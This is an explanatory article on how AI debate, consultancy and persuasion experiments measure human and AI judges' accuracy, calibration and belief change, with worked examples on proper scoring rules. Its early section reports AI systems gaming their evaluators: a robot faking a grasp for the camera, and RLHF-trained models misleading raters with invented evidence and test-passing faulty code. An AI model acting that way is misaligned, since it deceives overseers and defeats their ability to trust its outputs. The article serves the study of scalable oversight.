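# Measuring judge accuracy and calibration in AI debate and persuasion experiments

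## What debate, consultancy and persuasion experiments measure

Debate, consultancy and persuasion experiments study how a person's judgment changes after they hear arguments from an AI system. The participant states a belief, reads the AI's arguments or talks to it, and then states the belief again. A human expert can stand in for the AI. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers to a question. In a consultancy, one adviser argues for an assigned answer while the participant asks questions. A persuasion study also has one adviser, but the researchers compare the people who talked to it with a control group who had a different conversation. The judge is the person who decides at the end what is true, though researchers sometimes use a weaker AI model as the judge because it is cheaper and faster. Persuasion researchers call the judge a "participant" or "persuadee". Many of the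 experiments ask for a credence, the probability from 0 to 1 that a person gives to a claim being true.

### Why the judge's accuracy matters

Developers train many language models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or rank a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes RLHF and a variant in which an AI supplies the ratings as common in current training. Approval also serves as a check after training, when someone reads an answer and decides whether to rely on it. In both cases, approval is only as reliable as the rater's ability to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

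OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an early example in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object while human evaluators watched through a camera. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. It learned this because training rewarded whatever looked right to the evaluators.

Text leaves more room for the same failure. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a computer program. After RLHF the evaluators approved the models' outputs more often, by 6 to 14 points depending on the task, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that still passed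 the simple tests evaluators tended to run. An AI judge has the same weakness. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge, and the judge's approval kept rising after the share of correct solutions had begun to fall. (Adding a critic that argued against each solution delayed the problem.)

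Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general task of getting accurate supervision from a supervisor that knows less, or reasons less well, than the system it supervises.

### Debate as an oversight proposal

The idea of using a second AI to point out flaws in an answer through debate comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). People can demonstrate some tasks themselves and recognise success in others, such as a robot's backflip, but the paper is concerned with answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to notice. In the proposed debate, two agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim, which the paper treats as empirical, that "it is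 harder to lie than to refute a lie."

One of their examples shows how a weak judge could settle a question it couldn't answer alone. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, too many for the judge to count. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of those figures must be wrong too. Bob points to a half he thinks is wrong, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and test that one number. In complexity theory terms, a judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, to computations that stay manageable as problems grow) can answer questions in the class P on its own, and questions in NP by checking a proof from a single adviser. With two optimal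 debaters, it can answer any question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in many board games.

Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. Human judges are not algorithms, and they worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear or fail to follow the argument. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, also published in 2018, raised a related doubt about whether people could judge accurately if the debaters were better than they are at persuasion and deception. No theorem answers that question, so researchers began running experiments.

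In the original proposal, both agents may defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually instead assign the right answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other, to measure how often the honest debater wins.

### One question in three designs

In an invented example, the question is why the Harrow bridge closed in 1931. Answer A is that the river had washed the gravel from under its piers. Answer B is that its steel deck had cracked. A forty-page inspection report gives A as the reason.

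A debate might run as follows, under rules like those in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The judge reads the question and both answers, but not the report, and states a credence of about 0.5 in each. Two debaters who have read the report write their opening statements at the same time, so neither can respond to the other. The debater for B quotes a line about a crack in the deck. In the next round, the debater for A quotes the following line, which says that workmen repaired the crack in 1928. The software marks these quotations as genuine, so the judge can trust the wording, if not the interpretation. After each round, the judge may ask questions, then states a new credence and decides whether to continue.

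Experiments differ in whether judges take part in the debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), judges took part in three fixed rounds. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges read a finished debate.

A consultancy has one adviser, the consultant, instead of two debaters, and the consultant is randomly assigned to defend A or B. A consultant defending B can quote the passage about the crack and leave out the repair. Nobody will correct the omission, so the judge has to think to ask when the crack appeared and what happened to it. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that judges in both designs could receive the same amount of argument and quotation per round.

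The consultant's honesty rate is the share of cases in which it argues for the correct answer, usually 50%. At that rate, as in debate, the judge learns nothing from the mere fact that someone is arguing for a given answer. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with a single expert whom the judge cannot trust. A 50% rate also makes consultancy easy to beat, because a judge who always believes the consultant is right only half the time, compared with 90% of the time at a 90% rate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. They added a condition in which the judge answers with no adviser, and another, open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which side to argue.

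In a persuasion study, the bridge question becomes the statement "The Harrow bridge closed because its steel deck had cracked." Participants rate their agreement from 0 to 100. They are then randomly assigned to chat with an AI that argues for the statement or, in the control group, with an AI about something unrelated, such as gardening. Everyone then rates the statement again. Suppose both groups start at an average of 48, and the first ends at 58 and the control group at 50. The estimated effect is 8 points, the first group's 10-point rise minus the 2 points that ratings rose when people chatted about something else and answered a second time. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used this design to study political attitudes, averaging three ratings per statement and adjusting for each person's starting point.

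The AI in the invented study argued for a false claim, but the 8-point figure doesn't show that. Hackenburg and colleagues had participants discuss British policy stances, which have no answer key. Some persuasion experiments use questions with correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), for example, AI and human persuaders argued for correct or incorrect answers. Such a study closely resembles a consultancy experiment.

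### Building a gap in expertise

We learn little from an experiment on oversight if the judge could have answered the question alone. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), the key requirement for tests on factual questions is that the question be too hard for a person to answer without help. No AI system yet exceeds people at everything, so experimenters have to create the gap in ability between the AI and the judge.

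The oldest method is to hide a text from the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested using debaters who know more than the judge in place of debaters who think better. In their first test, two programs saw a handwritten digit while the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only the few pixels they revealed. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. Because the stories were fiction, general knowledge was almost useless, and in 91% of the debates the judge's opening credence was between 45% and 55%. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also showed the full story only to the debaters. This method creates a clean gap between debaters and judge, but an unusual one, because a judge who could read the story would usually need no adviser, while a layperson gains little from reading a proof in advanced mathematics.

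Another method is to pick subjects that the judge has not studied. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). This comes closer to real ignorance of a field, but some judges will already know something or hold a firm opinion, so the researchers must record each judge's beliefs beforehand. In the bridge example, the researchers would ask about the hydraulics of river piers and let the judge see everything the debaters see.

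Experimenters can also create the gap by having a weaker model judge a stronger one. Kenton and colleagues did this with mathematics, logic and science questions as well as hidden texts, arguing that superhuman systems will differ from people in reasoning and not just in access to documents. The size of the gap between models is hard to measure. Carro and colleagues, whose debaters were also stronger models than their AI judges, estimated it from general benchmark rankings and acknowledged that this measure is limited. A weak model's errors also may not resemble a person's. Short deadlines, like those Wen and colleagues set, can also put a judge at a disadvantage, although they test the effects of haste as much as those of ignorance.

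### What counts as the truth

Experimenters score a judge against an answer they treat as correct, called the ground truth, and its source varies. For mathematics problems, it is a reference answer. For programs, Wen and colleagues used about 34 tests per problem. Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. For the hidden stories, Michael and colleagues kept only questions that most readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds with the story and that every reader got right when they had unlimited time.

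Even that filter leaves some bad questions. Debaters who knew the stories later rated 10% of the official answers fully arguable and another 3% probably or definitely wrong. Michael and colleagues estimated from these ratings that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%. They told their judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, which is slightly different from working out what is true. A judge may therefore lose points for a sensible reading of an ambiguous story.

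Experiments can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions with an answer key, but oversight matters most where no key exists. Kenton and colleagues handled this in their mathematics study by keeping the key out of training under the AI judge and using it only to check whether the judge was being fooled. Applying the result to questions without a key would remain an inference even if the study's key were better.

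### Four outcomes

Researchers use phrases such as "debate works" or "AI is persuasive" to describe results on at least four different measures. Final accuracy is the share of the judge's final answers that are correct. Accuracy gain is how much the interaction improved the judge's accuracy, which experimenters estimate by comparison with either the same judge's earlier answers or a group with no adviser. Calibration is how closely the judge's confidence matches how often the judge is right, so a well-calibrated judge is right about 80% of the time when 80% sure. Belief shift is the change in a stated belief, regardless of whether the belief is true, and persuasion researchers count it as positive when the belief moves toward the persuader's position.

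In a hypothetical experiment, four judges each answer ten questions like the one about the bridge, before and after hearing a single adviser. The adviser argues for the right answer on five questions and the wrong answer on the other five.

| Judge | Right before | Right after (final accuracy) | Accuracy gain | Confidence after | Confidence minus accuracy | Average belief shift towards the adviser |
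|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | +30 points | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Cem | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | +30 points | 95% | +15 points | 0 |
| Dee | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 | 60% | +10 points | +20 points |

Ana, Ben and Cem have the same final accuracy. Ana already knew most of the answers and changed none of them, so the adviser did not improve her score. Ben started with a 50% guess on every question, and the conversation helped him. Cem gave the same answers as Ben but was far too sure of them, which would matter to anyone deciding when to ask for a second opinion.

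Ben has a zero in the last column because his credence moved by 30 points on every question, five times towards the adviser and five times away, which averages to zero. He mostly believed the adviser when it was right and mostly doubted it when it was wrong, but the average shift towards the adviser doesn't measure that.

On each of ten questions, Dee gave the adviser's answer a 40% chance of being right at the start and a 60% chance at the end, so she reversed all ten of her answers. The adviser was right half the time, so she had five right before and five after. Her confidence was 60% both times and her accuracy 50%, which made her overconfident by 10 points. If the adviser had argued for the correct answer every time, the same 20-point shift would have taken her from none right to all ten.

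## How judges are asked for their credence

The results for Ana, Ben, Cem and Dee rely on treating confidence as a probability. Many experiments collect a number that looks like a probability but can't be interpreted as one. The question a judge is asked and the labels on the scale determine whether researchers can measure her calibration or only her accuracy.

### The formats in use

In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge divided 100% between the two answers, say 70% for A and 30% for B. This split is the judge's credence, and subtracting an early split from a later one gives the change in belief. The software helped judges learn what the numbers meant by showing a bar graph of the score they would get under their current split if A was correct and if B was. Judges also found out the correct answer at the end of each session. The same 19 people did all the judging and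 human debating between February and August 2023, so many had a good deal of practice.

Most people are not used to dividing their beliefs into percentages, and other researchers have used an easier format in which judges choose an answer and rate their confidence in it. Rahman and colleagues had judges mark a claim as true or false and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Carro and colleagues had judges pick one of two statements and rate their confidence on the same scale, from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"). *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used this format for a ten-question quiz, which people took while a human or an AI tried to persuade them to choose a right or wrong answer.

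*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser measure. Participants read a debate about a detective story, chose the side they thought was accusing the real culprit, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. The researchers had screened the debates with six language models, which rated their confidence from 1 to 5, so the human and model ratings are on different scales.

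The agreement ratings that Hackenburg and colleagues collected have the same range as a percentage but measure something else.

| What the judge gives | Used by | What it yields directly | What it does not yield directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A split of 100% between two answers | Michael and colleagues | Preferred answer, credence, change in credence | A preferred answer when the split is exactly 50–50 |
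| A choice, plus confidence from 0 to 100 | Rahman and colleagues; Carro and colleagues; Liu, Salvi and colleagues | Preferred answer, and a ranking of judgments by confidence | A credence, unless researchers assume what the scale means |
| A choice, plus confidence on seven points | Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues | Preferred answer, and a rougher ranking | A credence, unless researchers assign a percentage to each point |
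| Agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 | Hackenburg and colleagues | Direction and size of a change in attitude | Accuracy, credence or calibration, on any assumption |

### Two readings of the same rating

Suppose a judge in the Harrow bridge experiment picks answer A, that the river washed away the gravel, and rates her confidence at 20. If that rating is a probability, she gives A a 20% chance and B an 80% chance, so she should have picked B. When there are only two answers, a judge who picks the one she thinks is more likely must give it at least 50%.

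She is probably using the scale differently, with 0 for a pure guess and 100 for certainty. Each point of confidence then adds half a percentage point to a starting probability of 50%, so her 20 means 60%. Carro and colleagues label 0 "not at all confident", which fits this reading well, because someone with no idea which statement is true has no confidence in her pick but still has an even chance of being right.

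Judges do use the bottom of the scale. Rahman and colleagues put initial ratings of 0 to 40 in a "low" confidence group, and their published percentages imply that this group contained at least 30 of their 448 debates and 55 of their 448 consultancies. The same percentages imply that low-confidence judges were initially right about 57% of the time in the debates and 49% in the consultancies. If their ratings had been well-calibrated probabilities, they would have been right at most 40% of the time. The groups are small, but accuracy close to 50% is what we would expect if judges gave low ratings to show that they were guessing.

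The choice of reading can change a judge's score a lot. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the chosen answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table shows the score under each reading for the judge who picked A with a confidence of 20, averaged over ten such answers, six of which were right.

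| Reading of the rating | Credence in the chosen answer | Brier score if right | Brier score if wrong | Average, six right out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 is a probability | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 0 is a guess, 100 is certainty | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

On the first reading, this judge does far worse than someone who always says 50%. On the second, she does slightly better, and since she was right 60% of the time, she is also perfectly calibrated. The two readings give the same probability only at a rating of 100, and the second can also produce the worse score. It turns a rating of 80 into 90%, so a wrong answer at that rating has a squared error of 0.81 instead of 0.64.

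The measured change in a judge's credence also depends on the reading. A judge who moves from "true, 60" to "false, 60" has lowered her credence in the claim from 0.60 to 0.40 on the first reading, and from 0.80 to 0.20 on the second, a change three times as large.

Rahman and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, but both depend on how they converted the ratings to probabilities. Debate would probably still score better under a different conversion, because judges were also right more often after debate. It is less certain that the debate judges did better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%, since a different conversion could change a score by more than the 0.019 difference.

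Some analyses need no conversion. Carro and colleagues checked whether judgments above a given confidence rating were more often right, which depends only on the order of the ratings, and that order is the same on either reading. When votes are weighted by confidence, however, converting the ratings can change the winner. If two judges pick A with ratings of 30 each and a third picks B with a rating of 70, B wins by 70 to 60. If the weights are instead the converted probabilities of 65%, 65% and 85%, A wins by 130 to 85.

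Researchers could convert the seven-point scale to probabilities by spacing the points evenly from 50% to 100%, so that the middle point means 75%, but participants may not have interpreted the scale that way. Researchers could instead use the share of correct answers at each point as its probability. This works for predicting how reliable future answers will be, but it can't show whether the original judges were calibrated, because the conversion makes them calibrated by definition.

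### Agreement is not a credence

A credence is about a claim that is either true or false, such as "The Harrow bridge closed because its steel deck had cracked." A judge can be 70% sure of this claim, and researchers can later score her answer. "The council should have rebuilt the Harrow bridge" is instead a policy stance. Someone who gives it 70 out of 100 may think rebuilding was a fairly good idea, or an excellent idea that cost too much, and researchers can't use any record to check whether 70 was too high.

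An agreement rating also doesn't separate how far a person leans from how sure she is. She might be certain that rebuilding had modest merits. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a persuasion experiment with 1,500 participants, recorded agreement and confidence separately, each from 0 to 100. Before the treatment, average agreement in its three groups was between 49 and 51, while average confidence was between 61 and 63. Treating the agreement ratings as credences would have led a reader to think these people were unsure, though on average they said they were not.

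Ratings of opposite policies don't have to add up to 100, whereas credences in a claim and its denial should. For example, a person who dislikes both options can give 30 to rebuilding the bridge and 30 to leaving it closed.

Researchers can still split agreement scores at the midpoint and count how many opponents became supporters, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in addition to reporting average effects. This count is easy to understand, but it includes a person who moves from 49 to 51 and leaves out one who moves from 5 to 45.

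If a statement is factual, researchers can ask participants how likely it is to be true instead of how much they agree with it, which produces a credence to score. Rewording the scale this way would not help with policy stances.

### Asking before as well as after

An initial measurement of credence gives each judge a personal baseline. Liu, Salvi and colleagues instead used a comparison group of 180 people, who took the quiz alone and got 70.2% of the answers right. Comparing this group with the quiz takers exposed to persuasion gives the average effect of persuasion but doesn't show which quiz takers changed their minds.

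The baseline also makes estimates more precise, because much of the variation in final ratings was already present at the start. If initial and final ratings have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the initial rating leaves 1 − *r*² of the variance in final ratings. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency*, initial attitudes had a standard deviation of about 25 points. With 500 people in each of two groups and the same standard deviation in final ratings, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 1.6 points. If the correlation was 0.8, adjustment would cut this to about 0.95 points. Reaching that precision without adjustment would take nearly three times as many participants.

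Asking judges for their credence before an argument may change the credence they report afterward. A judge who first answers 80 may adjust too little from that number (anchoring) or stay near it to avoid looking fickle. Or, when the same slider reappears after the argument, she may conclude that the researchers want her to move it (a demand effect).

A control group cancels out any drift from answering twice, but it can't show whether the first question made people more or less responsive to the argument. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) calls such a change priming bias. The effect in the invented persuasion study on the Harrow bridge was 8 points. Suppose two more groups, one given the argument and one not, were asked only at the end and averaged 61 and 50. The effect without a first question would be 11 points, and the 3-point difference would be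 priming bias.

Asking the question after the debate also creates a problem when researchers want to compare kinds of judges, such as those who started out right and those who started out wrong. The debate may change what judges say they used to believe, which is the post-treatment bias in the paper's title. The paper also discusses a compromise in which researchers randomly assign people to answer before or after the treatment.

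Political scientists have tested the effect of a first measurement by running the same experiments with and without one. In the most influential comparison, *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) found across six studies that a first measurement substantially increased precision. Their preprint, *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, reported "little to no bias". Other researchers quickly adopted the practice. A follow-up paper, *repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, counted 198 citations of the study by January 2025, 88 of which served only to justify asking twice. In *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, Jordan, Trexler and Ollerenshaw objected that this shift in practice rested on a single study. Their partial replication, later published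 as *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, varied the design of six classic experiments in three samples totalling 13,163 US adults. As the later title indicates, it favoured asking twice in most cases.

This is good evidence for persuasion studies, which are also survey experiments on attitudes. It is weaker evidence for debates, where the judge takes a position on a fact and then listens to someone attack it. The format of the initial question probably matters. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, nearly all the judges began close to 50%, so they had no earlier answer to defend, and any anchoring would have kept them near 50%. Carro and colleagues made judges choose a statement even on subjects they knew nothing about, so even a judge who guessed was on record as having picked a side. Rahman and colleagues also required an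 initial choice, and their judges completed several sessions each, so after the first one they knew they would be asked again. Since both teams questioned every judge beforehand, their results can't show how much the initial question affected the judges' later answers.

Hackenburg and colleagues have some evidence about demand effects. They contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that 1.9 points of the AI's original 12.9-point effect on attitudes remained. They argue that people who had only been trying to please the researchers would be unlikely to show an effect months later. That is a fair argument about the remaining 1.9 points, but the follow-up can't show whether the other 11 were persuasion that faded or politeness that ended with the session.

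Other questions asked before the verdict can also influence judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, who were testing rhetorical tricks, waited until after the verdict to ask participants whether they had noticed any bias, so that nobody would read the debate looking for it.

### Rounding and the meaning of 50

People tend to give round numbers, but rounding does little harm to a Brier score. If a judge's real credence is *p* and she reports *r*, her expected score rises by (*p* − *r*)². Rounding 53% to 50% adds 0.0009. Using 50% to mean "I don't know" or "I'd rather not say" can raise the score more. If a judge's credence in A is 65% but she reports 50%, she adds 0.0225, and the researchers can't tell that she favoured A.

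An exact 50–50 split also leaves researchers without a chosen answer, so if they want an accuracy figure, they have to count the split as half right, count it as wrong or drop it. Asking judges to choose an answer first avoids this problem but produces the low-confidence guesses described above.

Round numbers can be hard to sort into confidence groups because they often fall on the boundaries. Rahman and colleagues describe their groups as 0–40, 40–70 and 70–100, so a report of 70, which many people might give, could belong to either the second or the third group.

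Michael and colleagues noticed that when AI systems did the debating, many of the judges' reports fell between 50% and 60%, where judges were better calibrated than elsewhere. They suspect that this explains why AI debate looked best calibrated when they counted the reports from every round. A judge who learns nothing from a debate and stays near 50% can still look well calibrated.

### Reports the debaters can see

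In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the debaters could see the judge's probabilities after every round. Their scores depended on the judge's final probability for their answer, so they could track how well they were doing. If the judge in the bridge debate dropped from 50% to 30% on answer A after reading about the crack, the debater for A would know to spend the next turn on the 1928 repair. The debater for B would know that the crack had swayed the judge and could keep returning to it.

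The judge's reported credence is therefore part of the debate as well as a measurement of it. Whether reporting it helps the judge depends on which debater makes better use of it, and on whether another round follows. In 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had changed which side they favoured and ended the session before either debater could respond.

Visible reports also give judges a reason to misstate their beliefs. Only the final split counts towards the judge's score, so a judge who plans to continue could, without penalty, report 90% for B just to provoke a stronger reply from the debater for A. Michael and colleagues don't describe anyone doing this, but their calibration curves include the splits from all rounds, so any such bluffs would have counted as beliefs.

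Carro and colleagues kept the judges' initial beliefs from the debaters, and the judges read completed debates, so no debater could adapt to them. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges personas that included beliefs about COVID-19, and varied whether the debaters knew the persona. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew it and 77.3% when they didn't. Knowing a judge's initial beliefs therefore made little difference to accuracy in that experiment, but the debaters saw a fixed profile rather than a credence that changed after each statement.

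## Scoring a credence against the truth

A scoring rule turns a reported credence and the correct answer into a number. Suppose a judge in the Harrow bridge experiment gives 70% to answer A and 30% to answer B. Her Brier score is 0.09 if A is correct and 0.49 if B is. Her log score, the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the correct answer, is −0.51 if A is correct and −1.74 if B is. Lower Brier scores are better, while higher log scores are better, up to a perfect score of 0. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, find both conventions in the literature.

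### Rules under which honesty pays

The judge doesn't know which answer is correct, so she can only work out her expected score, the average of the two possible scores weighted by her credence. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than her real credence, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. This assumes that she cares only about her average score and not about risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) drops that assumption. The idea of a proper scoring rule comes from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to devise a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

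Let *p* be the judge's real credence in A and *r* the credence she reports. Her expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

She can't change the last term, which depends only on what she believes. The squared term is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

Her expected log score is *p* log *r* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *r*). Using natural logarithms, since another base only multiplies everything by a constant, the slope of this expression as *r* changes is

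(*p* − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *r*)).

The slope is positive when *r* is below *p* and negative when *r* is above *p*. The expected score therefore peaks only at *r* = *p*, and the log score is strictly proper too.

Michael and colleagues scored their judges this way, and prove the same thing by showing that a dishonest report loses an amount equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They also deducted 0.05 from a judge's score each time she chose to continue the session. This doesn't affect the proof, because the deductions already made at any given point are the same whatever she reports. They add that the rule gives judges no reason to misreport in earlier rounds, but this overlooks the bluffing described above.

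A simpler rule would score the judge by the probability she gave to the correct answer. This linear rule is not proper. If her credence is *p* and she reports *r*, her expected score is *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), which equals (1 − *p*) + *r*(2*p* − 1). When *p* is above one half, this rises with *r*, so her best report is 100%. A judge who is 70% sure expects 0.58 if she says so and 0.70 if she claims to be certain. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) rejects the linear rule for continuous forecasts for the same reason.

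Plain accuracy is also a scoring rule, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is proper but not strictly proper, because a judge who is 70% sure of A expects 0.70 from any report above 50% for A. In Gneiting and Raftery's version, an exact 50–50 split earns half a point. This is the right way to handle such splits, because if they counted as wrong, a judge with no idea which answer is right would do better to report 51% for either one.

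### Savage's convex curves

In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage described every proper rule with finite scores at once. Treat all scores as rewards, so that the Brier score gets a minus sign, and let *G*(*p*) be the expected score of an honest judge whose credence is *p*. A rule is proper exactly when *G* is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downward, and the individual scores come from the graph's tangent lines:

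*S*(*r*, *x*) = *G*(*r*) + (*x* − *r*)*G*′(*r*),

where *x* is 1 if A is correct and 0 if B is. A judge with credence *p* who reports *r* expects *G*(*r*) + (*p* − *r*)*G*′(*r*). On a graph, this is the height at *p* of the tangent drawn at *r*. A convex curve is never below its tangents, so she can't do better than the curve itself, which she reaches by reporting *p*. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other report does worse and the rule is strictly proper.

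For the Brier score, *G*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*). For the log score, *G*(*p*) = *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is negative Shannon entropy. Both curves are U-shaped and lowest at 50%. The curve for plain accuracy is V-shaped, and because its sides are straight, a judge can exaggerate without lowering their expected score.

Any other strictly convex curve gives another strictly proper rule, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) adds that no two proper rules have the same curve. Researchers who want honest reports can therefore choose from infinitely many rules, and they need another reason to pick one.

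### Accuracy gain

The accuracy gain from a debate is the improvement in a judge's score between her first credence and her last. With the Brier score, it is the first penalty minus the last. With the log score, it is

log₂(final credence in the correct answer / initial credence in the correct answer),

and the unit is the bit. A judge gains one bit when she doubles the probability she gives to the correct answer. If she moves from 50% to 80% on the correct answer, she gains 0.68 bits, and if she moves from 50% to 80% on the wrong one, she loses 1.32. Michael and colleagues report that human debates gave their judges 0.09 bits per round on average, while consultancies and debates between AI systems gave 0.01 or less.

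The hypothetical judges Ben and Cem have the same accuracy but different scores. Both went from 50% guesses to eight right answers out of ten, Ben with 80% confidence and Cem with 95%. Ben's Brier score improved by 0.09 per question and Cem's by 0.07. The difference is much larger in bits, with a gain of 0.28 for Ben and 0.08 for Cem. Dee, who reversed all ten of her answers, gained nothing on either measure.

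Researchers can safely subtract the judge's initial score because she can no longer change it when she makes her final report, but dividing by it can give her a reason to misreport her belief. Suppose a judge started at 80% for A, and the debate has brought her down to 50%. Her initial penalty was 0.04 if A is correct and 0.64 if B is. If researchers express her final penalty as a fraction of her initial one, an error counts for 16 times as much when A is correct, and she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting about 94% for A. Gneiting and Raftery make a similar objection to the "skill scores" that meteorologists use, which are ratios that compare a forecaster's average score with that of a reference forecast and are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

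Paying judges for their gain would create a different problem, because a judge could increase the gain by starting with a bad report. The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, which Waghmare and Ziegel describe, pays the difference between a new score and an old one, but in such a market each participant normally replaces someone else's forecast rather than their own.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

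Suppose two judges each answer a long series of two-option questions, and each is right 74% of the time. One always says she is 95% sure and the other always says 74%, a difference that accuracy doesn't measure. The table compares their scores with those of someone who flips a coin and always says 50%.

| | Always says 95% | Always says 74% | Coin flip, always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score when right | −0.07 | −0.43 | −1 |
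| Log score when wrong | −4.32 | −1.94 | −1 |
| **Average log score** | **−1.18** | **−0.83** | **−1** |
| Brier score when right | 0.0025 | 0.0676 | 0.25 |
| Brier score when wrong | 0.9025 | 0.5476 | 0.25 |
| **Average Brier score** | **0.237** | **0.192** | **0.25** |

For the overconfident judge, the average log score is 0.74 × (−0.074) + 0.26 × (−4.322) = −1.18, and the average Brier score is 0.74 × 0.0025 + 0.26 × 0.9025 = 0.237. She does worse than a coin on the log score but better on the Brier score, although both rules are strictly proper.

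The accuracy she needs to beat the coin depends on the scoring rule. Under the log score, she scores 0.93 more than the coin for each right answer and 3.32 less for each wrong one, so she has to be right more than 78.2% of the time. Under the Brier score, she scores 0.2475 more and 0.6525 less, so she needs more than 72.5%. Her accuracy is 74%, so she beats the coin on the Brier score but not on the log score.

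Both rules rank the judge who says 74% first, as every strictly proper rule must, because 74% is the actual chance that one of these answers is right. The rules differ only in whether they score overconfidence as worse than admitting ignorance. More questions would not remove this difference, since the averages in the table are already the judges' long-run scores. Waghmare and Ziegel make the general point that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. In one comparison of real forecasts in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), the Brier and log scores rank two forecasting systems, ASSA and MCSTAT, in opposite orders.

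The human consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran came close to the hypothetical case. Judges were right 74% of the time, yet their average score was −1.24, and the researchers remark that the judges would have done better to flip a coin at the start. Part of the shortfall comes from the penalty for continuing, which was probably between 0.15 and 0.20 because sessions averaged four rounds. Without it, the judges would have scored only slightly worse than a coin flip. A reader who saw only the 74% would think that consultancy had helped the judges a good deal.

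### Errors made with near certainty

A wrong answer given with 99% confidence has a log score of −6.6, and one given with 99.9% confidence scores −10.0. At 100% the score is minus infinity, and a single such answer makes the judge's average minus infinity too, however well she did on the other questions. The Brier penalties for the same three answers are 0.980, 0.998 and 1.

This matters with a slider that runs from 0 to 100, because some people will choose 0 or 100. Researchers using the log score have to block the end points or replace them with less extreme values, and the choice of values affects the result. If a judge gives one wrong answer in a hundred at full confidence, counting that confidence as 99% lowers her average score by 0.07 bits, and counting it as 99.9% lowers it by 0.10 bits. That is a large effect for an arbitrary choice when experimental conditions differ by a few tenths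 of a bit.

*Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) recounts that Savage excluded the log score from his theorem because it can be infinite. Gneiting and Raftery extend the theorem to include it by allowing a score of minus infinity when the forecaster gave zero probability to an outcome that occurs.

### Which decisions the scores count

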